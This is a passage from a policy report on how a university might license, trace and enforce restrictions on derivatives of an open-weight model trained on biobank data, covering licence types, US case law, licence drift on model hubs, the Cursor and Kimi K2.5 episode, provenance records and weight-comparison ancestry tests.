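Later reviews can then be much lighter. When the biobank approves the release, it can list the kinds of product it accepts, such as tools for hospital staff, and those it does not, such as insurance pricing. C would only have to tell the university what it was selling and confirm that its model had passed the required tests. A company with a product outside the list would need a full review, and it would know this before spending money on development.

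## Writing a model licence that binds later holders

A list of product types approved in advance helps only if holders of A's descendants know about it and have to follow it. The university would normally put such conditions in A's licence, which states what recipients may do with the model. Developers who publish weights mostly choose among four kinds of licence.

| Kind of licence | Examples | Commercial use | What a person who passes the model on must include |
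|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Apache 2.0, MIT, OpenMDW | Allowed | The licence and any copyright notices |
| Non-commercial | Creative Commons BY-NC | Forbidden | Credit to the author and a copy of the licence or a link to it |
| Use-restricted | The RAIL (Responsible AI Licence) family, Google's older Gemma terms | Allowed, except for listed uses | The same restrictions on use |
| Threshold-based | Meta's Llama licences, Moonshot's Kimi licences | Allowed, but large companies have extra duties | The licence or agreement |

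The kinds overlap. Llama's licences, for instance, combine their 700-million-user threshold with a list of banned uses.

Permissive licences are the most common. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 307 had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0, and 89 had custom licences that included rules on acceptable use. Another 17, all from Google's Gemma family, relied on a separate use policy, and 75 had no stated licence.

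A separate usage policy has little force if the licence contradicts it. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but most of them are under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose. Neither the licence nor the model page mentions the policy. A university would have the same problem if it released A under Apache 2.0 and asked on its website that people use it only non-commercially.

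Apache and MIT are software licences, and it is often unclear how they apply to weights. The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 to cover everything released with a model, including its weights, code, documentation and data. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would use the licence for future releases in four model families, among them Nemotron. By the end of August, OpenMDW (2026) listed 48 groups of releases under the licence, 30 of them from NVIDIA. The others included Arcee's Trinity and Poolside's Laguna 2.1.

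Other leading developers have changed their licence terms in different directions this year. State of AI, a guide for companies buying AI, lists Gemma and Qwen versions as restricted only if they date from before 2026, which suggests that the newer terms are looser. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, has made its terms stricter.

### What counts as a derivative

A's licence can apply to C, M and S only if its definition of a derivative covers them. Apache 2.0 bases its definition on copyright law, so a derivative work must contain changes that amount to "an original work of authorship". Even C might not qualify, because a training program made its changes, and S is even less likely to.

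OpenRAIL-M, the licence released with the first public version of Stable Diffusion in 2022, has a definition of derivatives written for models. The definition covers any model made by transferring patterns from the original's "weights, parameters, activations or output" so that the new model performs similarly. It explicitly includes distillation and the use of synthetic training data. If M had this licence, S would be a derivative as long as the company meant S to imitate M. Google's older Gemma terms define derivatives in much the same way but exclude the text a model generates.

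Other licences cover distillation by limiting what people may do with a model's output. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, collected several examples. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model's output to improve another large language model. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped the ban and instead required the improved model's name to begin with "Llama". Stability AI lets people use output from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but not to build a rival foundation model. Cohere's rule for Aya Expanse comes closest to the case of S, because it forbids generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, including to train a product.

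One model can also carry terms from two sources. DeepSeek released its distilled models under the MIT licence, but according to Chae and colleagues they also carry the terms of the models whose weights they started from. M likewise carries terms from both its parents. If the other parent had a permissive licence, the hobbyist could meet both sets of terms by applying A's stricter ones to the whole of M. But if it had a licence that forbids adding restrictions to a modified version, as the GPL and some other open-source licences do, no licence for M could meet both sets of terms, and the hobbyist should not publish it.

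### Why the terms may not reach a stranger

Suppose the university writes a broad definition, bans commercial use and makes everyone click "accept" before downloading A. If start-up C clicks, most American courts would treat this as a contract, provided the page made the terms easy to see. The university could then sue C for selling a product without permission.

A's terms are harder to enforce against the hobbyist. C publishes its model on a page that doesn't mention them, and the hobbyist downloads it without agreeing to anything. A contract binds only the people who make it, so the university has no contract with the hobbyist or with the company that sells S. It can sue C for leaving out the terms, but that does not stop anyone from using M.

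Copyright could fill the gap because anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission, even if they have never heard of the owner. The owner can attach conditions to that permission. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the author of model-railway software could enforce the conditions of an open-source licence through copyright. If copyright protected A's weights, the hobbyist would need the university's permission to copy C's model, which is A with small changes.

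Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not protect weights. American law requires a human author, but a training program sets the billions of numbers in a model, while the researchers choose only the data and the method. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, however they are written down, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that nobody can read, but Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ because they do not translate code that a person wrote. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, also places weights outside copyright, though he argues that companies have gained exclusive control by other routes over what AI systems learn.

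Claiming copyright in the training data or the accompanying software instead would help the university little. It doesn't own most of the text A was trained on, and the United States has no separate right that protects databases. A claim over the software would help even less, because many free programs can run the same weights.

Copyright law can even defeat a contract that C accepted. In the United States, state law governs contracts, but federal copyright law overrides any state-law claim that amounts to a copyright claim. Lawyers call this pre-emption, and courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a telephone directory on disc for non-commercial use only. An appeals court enforced the restriction, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it. But in *Genius v. Google* (2022), a website that published song lyrics it did not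 own sued Google for breaking its ban on copying them. Another appeals court rejected the claim because copyright law already covers the right to control copying that the website claimed. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge in California held that a social network could not use its terms to create a private copyright system over its users' posts.

Bans on distillation seem the most vulnerable because, as in the lyrics case, a developer would be trying to control the copying of text it does not own. Non-commercial terms have a better chance of surviving, since a court may see them as a request for payment from commercial users. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, are the most likely to survive because they protect interests that have nothing to do with copyright. For A, a rule against extracting participants' records should be in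 that group.

### How far the argument goes

Henderson and Lemley are predicting what courts will do. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order against someone for breaking a model's terms. Meta had come closest in March 2023, when it sent copyright notices to websites hosting leaked copies of LLaMA. It gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices.

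The argument is also weaker against someone who accepted the terms. Henderson and Lemley cite a count of five federal appeals courts that follow *ProCD*, although they doubt whether one of the five still does. In those courts the university could probably enforce a non-commercial term against C. *Putting GenAI on Notice* goes further and argues that a website's terms bind a company whose bot has collected the page containing them, because the company then has actual notice. A similar argument might work against a company that downloaded a model with its licence file. It would not help with M, whose page left out A's terms.

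Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) assume in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that copyright applies to models. They treat models as ordinary software components, for which American courts enforce licence conditions, and warn that someone who fails to pass on a required notice may lose permission to use the model. That is right if weights are like software, but Henderson and Lemley argue that they are not.

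A more convincing reply is that licences influence people who never go to court. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* quotes Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, who says that custom model licences create legal risk that real open-source licences do not. State of AI advises buyers to carry out a full legal review when a model has a custom licence. A careful company may therefore avoid A's descendants, or ask the university for permission, without knowing whether a judge would enforce the terms, but only if it has seen them.

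Chae and colleagues want developers to write use restrictions into licences designed for open-weight models. Clearer terms would strengthen the contract with C, but they cannot create a copyright that the law does not recognise. The university should assume that, at least in the United States, its licence binds only those who accept it.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. Under California's AI Transparency Act, developers of certain AI systems must include a licence term requiring licensees to keep the system's ability to mark AI-generated content. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statute imposes that duty to stop, so it applies whether or not anyone owns the weights.

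### How restrictions disappear

A licence also has to carry over to each new upload, when the publisher chooses a licence label afresh. Laufer and colleagues compared the labels of parent and child models across 320,065 links in their family trees of Hugging Face models, and found a different licence in 15% of cases, or about 48,000. If every step carried the same risk, a chain of three steps would keep its original label only about 61% of the time.

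Licence changes removed restrictions much more often than they added them. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences to best match the direction of the changes, and 84% of the changes followed that order. Gemma's terms came first, followed by several Llama and RAIL licences, while Apache 2.0 and most of the Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use came later. The order did not match strictness perfectly, since one RAIL licence came after Apache.

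When a derivative of a model under Gemma's terms had a different licence, it was most often Apache or MIT. The Gemma terms required anyone sharing a derivative to pass on the agreement, which banned uses such as sexual chatbots. Apache and MIT contain no such ban. Some models under the non-commercial CC BY-NC licence had derivatives under MIT, which lets anyone sell copies. A company that checked only the derivative's page would conclude that it could build a product with the model.

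Not every change was a breach. A developer can lawfully add restrictions to a permissively licensed model, or may have private permission to remove existing ones. Some labels are also wrong. OpenMDW found that the label on BAAI's OpenSeek-Small-v1 had at times named a different licence from the one in the model's files. Laufer and colleagues could compare only models with a named parent, and publishers who hide a model's origins may be more likely to drop its restrictions.

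In a later audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed models into the software that used them. The audit covered 1.6 million models and 140,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developer dropped restrictive clauses by using a permissive licence. The researchers also built a prototype tool that could resolve 86% of the licence conflicts they found in applications.

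Even permissive terms get lost, although they require very little. *Permissive-Washing* checked about 4,000 models labelled MIT, Apache or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. When a model did have both, fewer than 6% of the applications using it kept the notice, although 74% of the applications had complete licence files of their own. Programmers who maintain their own licence files apparently don't think of models as coming with licences.

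These figures suggest that carelessness and habit cause many of the losses. Few people would gain anything by deleting an MIT licence, which already allows commercial use. The university could therefore prevent some breaches by making A's terms easy to copy, for instance by putting them in a short file that fine-tuning software carries over automatically.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company, makes an AI code editor with more than a million daily users. On 19 March 2026 it launched a model called Composer 2. In the announcement, Cursor described the model's ability as "frontier-level" and credited the gains to its own training, but did not say which model it had started from.

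Within hours, a developer known as Fynn found out. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a program that displays network requests and saw a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The name suggested that the model was Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January, further trained with reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

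Cursor admitted the connection almost at once. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base next time. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company extended Kimi K2.5 with continued training, mostly on code. Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation, and confirmed that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) carried both companies' accounts.

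The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists that model's licence as a modified MIT licence. Moonshot introduced the modification with an earlier model, Kimi K2. It requires a company to "prominently display" the model's name in any product that has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month (quoted in Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). The rule also covers products that use derivative works of the model.

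Cursor probably had far fewer than 100 million users, but its revenue was well above the other threshold. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, notes that Cursor reportedly passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, which is about $83 million a month, or four times the limit.

Whether Cursor broke the licence depends on its arrangement with Fireworks. If Moonshot gave Fireworks separate commercial terms that also covered Cursor, those terms may have replaced the display rule. If Cursor was relying on the public licence, it should have shown Kimi's name in the editor from the first day, and naming Kimi in a technical report would not have been enough. Moonshot's statement makes the first possibility more likely, but neither VentureBeat nor eWeek reports the partnership's terms. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5 in May, it disclosed that it had again used Kimi K2.5, but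 Digital Applied could not confirm that the editor displayed the name.

Cursor's customers could not have checked any of this themselves, because they used Composer 2 through Cursor's servers and never received the weights or the licence file. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) argues that cloud services preserve licence duties in theory but hide them in practice. Fynn discovered the base model only because Cursor had left "kimi" in the model's internal name. If the company selling S gave its model a new name, it would face no pressure from such a discovery, and no one could trace S to A by comparing weights, because S contains none of A's.

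Moonshot changed its approach with Kimi K3 in July 2026. A business that sells access to models must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in a year. This trigger is sensible for such a large model because few organisations can run K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the companies that host it advertise that they do.

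Neither threshold would suit A, which runs on a laptop. Small companies could sell A's descendants for years without reaching $20 million. The biobank's participants would also object to an insurance-pricing tool no matter how little money it made, so the university's terms should depend on what the product does.

### Terms for model A

The university needs a contract that defines what a derivative is, when someone must ask permission and what they must pass on. The contract should name the acts that need permission, which is clearer than using the phrase "non-commercial" alone. Creative Commons defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation", and people could disagree about whether that covers a company that experiments with A before deciding whether to build a product.

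The table lists possible terms in plain words. In the invented lineage, the university could not enforce any of them as a contract against the company that sells S, because the company downloaded M without accepting any terms. The last column assumes instead that C and the hobbyist both passed the terms on and that the company clicked to accept them.

| Term | Reason for it | Enforceable against the seller of S if it had accepted the terms? |
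|---|---|---|
| "A derivative is any model that starts from A's weights, combines them with others, or learns from text written by A or another derivative." | Covers C, M and S | Probably for models that contain A's weights; doubtful for S |
| "Ask us before you sell A or a derivative, charge for access to it or use it in your business." | Lets the university and the biobank check the product | Probably for M; doubtful for S |
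| "Ask us before you use text from A or a derivative to train a model for sale." | Applies before S exists | Doubtful, because a court may see it as private copyright |
| "Do not try to recover anyone's records from A or a derivative." | Protects the biobank's participants | Probably, and this is the strongest term |
| "Name every model and dataset you used, and pass on our warnings and test results." | Keeps the lineage visible | Probably |
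| "Make the next person accept these terms before you give them A or a derivative." | Creates a new contract at each step | Probably for M; doubtful for S |
| "The university and the biobank may enforce these terms against anyone who has accepted them." | Deals with contracts the university did not sign itself | Probably, though the rules differ between countries |
| "A copy that someone publishes under looser terms does not change yours." | Stops a leak from releasing everyone | Probably |

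The enforcement term follows the plant treaty, under which FAO can act against either party to any transfer. Without this term, only the hobbyist could enforce the contract with the company that sells S, and the hobbyist has little reason to do so.

If the seller accepted no terms, the university has a few other options. It might argue that the company knew about the hobbyist's obligations and encouraged a breach, but that fails if the hobbyist never accepted any terms either. It might claim, as Henrietta Lacks's estate did, that the company has profited unfairly, although Henderson and Lemley expect pre-emption to restrict such claims too. If a court did recognise copyright in weights, the university could object to the company's copy of M, but it would still have trouble stopping sales of S, which contains none of those weights.

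The university should not adopt a ready-made licence unchanged. OpenRAIL-M, for instance, bans using a model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. That ban is reasonable for an image generator, but it could rule out a hospital tool that the biobank's committee would approve.

The licence should also give people a reason to accept its terms. Those who register could receive corrected versions of A, new safety tests and a quick answer about commercial use. Those who pass the terms on properly could be free of responsibility for what the next recipient does, as plant breeders are under the treaty. C would then have a reason to put an "accept" button on its own page, and the hobbyist would at least have seen the terms before making M.

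## Recording a model's ancestry and permitted uses

The hobbyist who made M can pass on A's terms only if start-up C names A on its page. C therefore needs to publish a provenance record. C should include it with the weights, so that people who get C's model from a repackager receive it too.

A model's name is not enough to identify it. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) gives the example of OLMoE-1B-7B, which has two releases whose names differ only in a four-digit date. Working out which one a developer used can take a lot of background knowledge. A record should therefore include a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from the weight files. Even a tiny change to the files gives a completely different hash, so the hash can identify a file but can't show which models it is related to. A compressed copy of C, for example,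 has a new hash even though it behaves almost identically. Each record therefore needs the hash of the model's parent as well as the model's own.

The table shows an invented example of C's record, in which the university and the biobank have approved C's tool for writing hospital letters.

| Field | C's entry | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | "C-Letters 1.0", with a permanent web address | Open the address |
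| Hash | A 64-character string calculated from the weight files | Recalculate it from the downloaded files |
| Parent | Model A 1.0, with the hash of A's weights | Compare C's weights with A's |
| Method | Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | Comparing the weights gives a rough idea |
| Datasets | Published medical guidelines and articles, listed by source; A's data included records of 30,000 biobank participants | Usually impossible without C's and the university's help |
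| Licence | The university's licence for A, in full | Compare it with the university's own copy |
| Permitted uses | Non-commercial research, plus the approved hospital tool | Ask the university |
| Safety tests | The university's test for leaked patient records and C's test for medical errors, with dates and results | Repeat C's test; only the university or the biobank can repeat the leakage test |
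| Contact | An address that C's staff monitor, and the university's address for problems with A | Write to both |

C's record should include A's whole record instead of a link to it, because web pages disappear. This takes almost no extra storage, since a record takes up a few kilobytes and A's weights take up several gigabytes. If everyone did this, the company that trains S would receive the records of M, C, A and M's other parent in one file.

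The company's own record should name M as a parent, even though S contains none of M's weights. Many developers would have trouble listing all of a model's parents. Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, which uses an AI agent to read papers, model pages and code and trace everything that went into a model. In four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, one training dataset for SmolLM3 depended on a classifier trained with the help of Llama. The developers did not know about some of the dependencies ModSleuth found.

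The researchers count any model that wrote, filtered or transcribed training data as a direct dependency, because it affected the final weights. Listing all of these models would make some records hundreds of lines long. A reasonable minimum is to list every model that supplied weights or training text, since A's licence would cover both.

### What the existing tools prove

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent in a base-model tag and mark the model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy or merge, but not as a distillation. The tag is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out, so it proves only that the publisher entered a name. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) had to allow for models listed as their own parents.

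A model card has more room for explanation, but Laufer and colleagues found that a child's card is about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivative models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". The text can still help identify a model's parent when the tag is missing. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program on the cards of 2,055 derived models, with the tags removed. The program collected the model names in the remaining text and found the right parent for 54% of the models.

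A bill of materials is a parts list in a format that software can read. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first made for software and now also have fields for models and datasets. In 2021 a US government agency, the NTIA, set seven minimum fields for software: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependencies, author of the list and time of writing. These fields can describe ancestry but leave out training data, licences and permitted uses. A draft update in 2025 proposed adding a hash and the licence, which would still not be enough for C.

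*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines CycloneDX bills that a free tool generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scored the bills 54 out of 100 for completeness on average. About 73% listed a licence, 39% a dataset, 17% the model's technical limitations and 10% its safety risks. None included an intended use, probably because the tool failed to extract it. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. A bill can therefore have all its required fields and still contain almost no information, and one that software generates from a model's page adds no new evidence.

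A digital signature shows who made a statement. To sign its weights, C would calculate their hash and use a secret key to produce a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a free tool for this in 2025. A valid signature shows that someone with C's key signed exactly these files, which helps users spot a doctored model under C's name. It does not show that C's statements are true, because C could validly sign a record that leaves out A. But C would find it hard to deny making the false statement later.

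A signature can be much better evidence of permission than of ancestry. If the university signs a statement that C may sell its hospital tool, that statement is the university's permission, but signing a claim about a model's ancestry doesn't make the claim true. C's record should therefore carry C's signature on the facts and the university's signature on the permission.

Attested training provides evidence about ancestry by recording the training as it happens. Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems that do this. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and computing environment. AICert and Laminator also use special chips that can sign a report of the program they ran and the files they used. Such a report could show that C's training started from A's weights, even if C wanted to hide this.

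However, a dataset's hash does not show where the text came from. If the company trained S on attested hardware, the report would identify the training file but would not show that M had written it. Buyers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the method cannot document models that already exist. Cost should not be a problem for a training run as small as C's.

### How complete the records are

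*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map called the Model Atlas, with arrows from each model to those made from its weights. Most of the arrows are missing, because fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face had a recorded parent. In February 2026 Wei and colleagues found a recorded parent for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29.4%, even though they searched other metadata when the parent tag was blank. The number of models had grown by about a million since the Atlas paper, with no sign that records had improved.

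The Atlas paper gives 60% as the share of models with no model card, but Bin Adil and Aamir cite it for the claim that over 60% of models document no parent. The 60% figure itself looks too high, since Laufer and colleagues collected the cards themselves and found one for 67% of models, although the shortest was only 11 characters long.

Popular models seem to have better records. Horwitz and colleagues found licence details for 8% of all models, while Erfan and colleagues found them for 73% of models with more than 100 downloads. The two groups used different methods, so popularity may not explain the whole gap.

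A blank parent field can mean that a model has no parent or that its publisher did not name one. The 1.8 million models without a recorded parent in February included both kinds, so the share of derived models with a recorded parent depends on how many models are derived:

recorded share = 29.4% ÷ share of all models that are derived

Nobody knows what share of the models on Hugging Face are derived from others, so it is unclear how often publishers name the parent when there is one. If 40% of models are derived, publishers name the parent about 74% of the time, but if 80% are, they name it only 37% of the time. Longpre and colleagues checked the most popular models by hand, but doing the same for millions would take far too long. Hugging Face could remove most of the ambiguity by requiring publishers to either name a parent or select "trained from scratch" or "unknown".

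Small gaps add up over a long chain. S is three links from A: A to C, C to M and M to S. If publishers record each link with a probability of 0.8, independently of one another, the chance of a complete chain is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

The chance of a complete record falls to 41% if the company also needs the link to M's other parent. An eight-link chain, like the longest that ModSleuth found, would be complete only 17% of the time. For a three-link chain to be complete 95% of the time, publishers would have to record each link about 98% of the time.

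Real links are not independent. Careful developers may prefer well-documented parents, which would make complete chains more common than this calculation suggests. But the link from M to S is much less likely to be recorded than the others, because the company never publishes S.

### How biobanks encode permitted uses

Even with a complete family tree, the company selling S would have to read several licences to learn what it may do. Biobanks simplify this task with the Data Use Ontology (DUO), a list of standard codes for the permissions attached to data. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) adopted it in 2019. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 25 terms. Some give a broad permission, such as any research, health research or research on one disease. Others, called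 modifiers, add conditions. Each code's meaning is permanent, so a dataset's conditions stay the same as committees change.

The codes also help settle what "no commercial use" means. Lawson and colleagues report that some committees think the phrase excludes companies, while others think it excludes anyone with a commercial purpose. DUO has one code for use by non-profit organisations only, another for non-commercial use only and a third that requires both. A drug company doing basic research would fail the non-profit condition but could meet the non-commercial one. The reverse would be true of a university selling a product.

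The Broad Institute's software system, DUOS, compares these codes with a researcher's request, as Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*. The researcher chooses codes that describe the project, and DUOS checks whether the project's purpose is the same as, or narrower than, the use the dataset permits. A health study can therefore use data that is open to any research, but a general study cannot use data reserved for health research. The request must also satisfy the modifiers.

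In a test on 51 requests, DUOS reached the same decision as the human committee every time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system that disagreed with the committee on 6% of requests would still have about a 4% chance of matching all 51. The committee can also be wrong, and the system's decisions depend on researchers describing their plans honestly. Lawson and colleagues report that DUO's codes matched about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined, so a person still needs to read the few that don't match.

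Committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected fully automated decisions and doubted that software could judge sensitive cases that depend on their social context. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of committee members, 86% said such software would help with record-keeping and audits, and 63% expected it to save time.

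The total number of datasets labelled with DUO overstates how widely it has been adopted. By February 2021 custodians had labelled over 200,000 datasets, but 203,900 of them came from a Japanese biobank network that counted every sample as a dataset. The other custodians in the count had labelled about 2,500 in total.

### Could the codes travel with weights?

Attaching the codes to a model would be easy. Each file in Safetensors, a common format for weights, starts with a text header that has room for short notes. The university could put the codes for health research and non-commercial use in A's header, and every exact copy would keep them. Anyone could delete them, although this would change the file's hash. Fine-tuning software creates new files, so its developers would have to program it to copy the codes.

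Software could also work out the codes for a merge. M should have only the uses that both parents allow, and every condition attached to either parent should apply to it. If A allowed only health research and the other parent allowed any research, M would be limited to health research. If the other parent instead allowed only research on human ancestry, M would have no permitted uses, and the hobbyist would learn this before publishing M.

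DUO would need new codes, because the 2021 version has none for training a model on data, publishing its weights or training another model on its output. GA4GH lets anyone propose a new term, though it asks for evidence of a practical need. Even then, the codes could not express every condition the biobank might set, such as allowing a hospital tool but not insurance pricing, so they should accompany the full licence rather than replace it.

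Biobank committees can refuse to release data, but nobody can stop a person who already has M from ignoring its codes. The codes would mainly help honest companies. Before training S, the company could scan M automatically, find the non-commercial condition inherited from A and ask for permission. This benefit justifies using the codes because they cost very little.

### Tags, platform rules or a public registry

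Someone also has to make developers keep these records. The main choices are to leave record-keeping to publishers, have platforms such as Hugging Face require it, or set up a public registry.

| Approach | Cost | Privacy | Resistance to false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tags | Almost nothing | Publishers reveal only what they choose | Very low, because anyone can leave the field blank or invent an answer |
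| Platform requirement | Low, with a short form and automatic checks | Publishers must name a model's parents in public | Moderate for models that contain a parent's weights; low for distilled models |
| Public registry | High, because it needs permanent staff, identity checks and an appeals process | It can keep trade secrets confidential | Moderate if staff check entries and a regulator can punish lies; still low for distilled models |

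Years of voluntary tagging have left gaps in model metadata, and Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill them in by hand. Horwitz and colleagues think compulsory documentation would fail too, comparing it to code documentation, which few people write although it is widely recommended. They are probably right about long documents, but a publisher can name a model's parent in seconds, and a platform can refuse the upload until that field is filled in.

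A platform could also check many of the answers. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to sample the weights of a model the size of A. Hugging Face was adding over 100,000 models a month in 2025, and checking 100,000 models of that size a month would take about five computers running full-time. This would catch many people who falsely chose "trained from scratch", although some would choose "unknown" or move to another site.

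A platform rule would not affect the company selling S, because the company never uploads S. A public registry could cover commercial products as well. China has part of such a system. Since 2024 its internet regulator has told providers of public AI products to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use. This links a product to a model but does not reveal the model's ancestors.

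Companies will object to telling competitors which models and data they use. A registry could let them keep the list of models and data confidential and file only its hash. In a dispute, the company would show the list to a regulator, who could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the list since the filing date. The company might still have lied in the original list. Participants' privacy is easier to protect, because a record only has to name the biobank and the conditions on its data.

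A registry should cover only models trained on restricted data, such as A, and models inside products on sale, such as S, because registering every hobbyist's fine-tune would waste a lot of effort. For C's release and for M, a compulsory parent field on the platform would be enough. The company selling S can currently hide its use of M by saying nothing, but with a registry it would have to lie to a public body and risk a penalty.

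## Testing ancestry when the record is missing or disputed

If start-up C does not name A, or the company selling S says nothing about M, the university has to look for evidence in the models themselves. Biologists have the same problem with cell lines, because cells from two people can look alike under a microscope and flasks are easy to mislabel.

HeLa cells, the line that began with Henrietta Lacks, grow so fast that a stray drop can take over another culture. The laboratory may then send the culture to colleagues under its old name. In 1966 the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that 18 human cell lines from supposedly different donors all carried an enzyme variant found in HeLa cells. The variant is rare in people who are not of African descent, and some of the donors were white. Many laboratories still kept using the lines. In *The Ghosts of HeLa* (2017), Horbach and Halffman found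 32,755 articles based on misidentified cells and estimated that half a million other papers had cited them. Some of those articles are still sound, because certain experiments work on almost any human cell, but a study of liver cancer is of little use if its cells came from a cervical tumor.

DNA profiling made these errors much easier to detect. Laboratories count short stretches of repeated DNA at several places in the genome, where the number of repeats varies from person to person. They then compare the sample's variants with those of a reference, ideally tissue from the original donor:

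match = 2 × shared variants ÷ (variants in sample + variants in reference)

If two samples each have 16 variants and share 14, the match is 87.5%. Under an American standard from 2011, a match of 80% or more is a sign that two samples come from the same donor. The threshold is below 100% because cancer cells gain and lose DNA as they grow. In *Widespread Intraspecies Cross-Contamination of Human Tumor Cell Lines Arising at Source* (1999), MacLeod and colleagues reported that 45 of 252 human cell lines, or 18%, were not what their suppliers claimed.

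Journals and funders took much longer to ask for these checks. Since 2016, NIH has expected grant applicants to explain how they will authenticate cell lines and other key materials. The *International Journal of Cancer* made authentication compulsory. *Cell Line Authentication* (Souren et al., 2022) reported that at least 5% of the human cell lines in manuscripts the journal considered were misidentified. The journal rejected about 4% of manuscripts for severe cell-line problems, but other journals later published most of them. If only one model-sharing platform checked ancestry, it would probably lose some uploads to its competitors.

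A DNA profile can't distinguish two cell lines from the same donor or show which of two related cell lines came first. Most tests of model ancestry have the same limits.

### What the tests measure

A tester starts with an innocent explanation, called the null hypothesis, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if that explanation were true. Tests for models use different null hypotheses, so the same model can be "unrelated" under one test and a descendant under another.

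| What the tester has | Statistic | Null hypothesis | What counts as an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' weights | How well corresponding parts of the weights line up | The models began training from separate sets of random numbers | Any model with its own random start, even if it learned from the other's outputs |
| An interface to the suspect model | How often two models choose the same next token | The suspect agrees with the candidate parent no more than with other models | Independently developed models that serve as controls |
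| A mark planted before release | How many secret prompts produce the planted answer | The suspect gives planted answers only by chance | Any model made without the marked weights |

### Comparing weights

A model's finished weights retain traces of the random numbers from which training began. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to calculate exact p-values for the hypothesis that two models were trained independently. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary, so reordering them consistently doesn't change the model's behavior. Units in the same position in two models should therefore resemble each other no more than any other pair if the models are unrelated, but should match if one model descends from the other.

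The simplest version compares the real A with shuffled copies. If A resembles the suspect more closely than any of 999 shuffled copies does, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest match and calculates how unlikely the resulting order is, which can give far smaller p-values. Neither version depends on what data the models were trained on.

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on 21 models with Llama 2's design and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, which is 37.5% of Llama 2's own total and close to firm B's 40%. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2. A second method compares models of different designs and can show which parts they share, but it does not give exact p-values.

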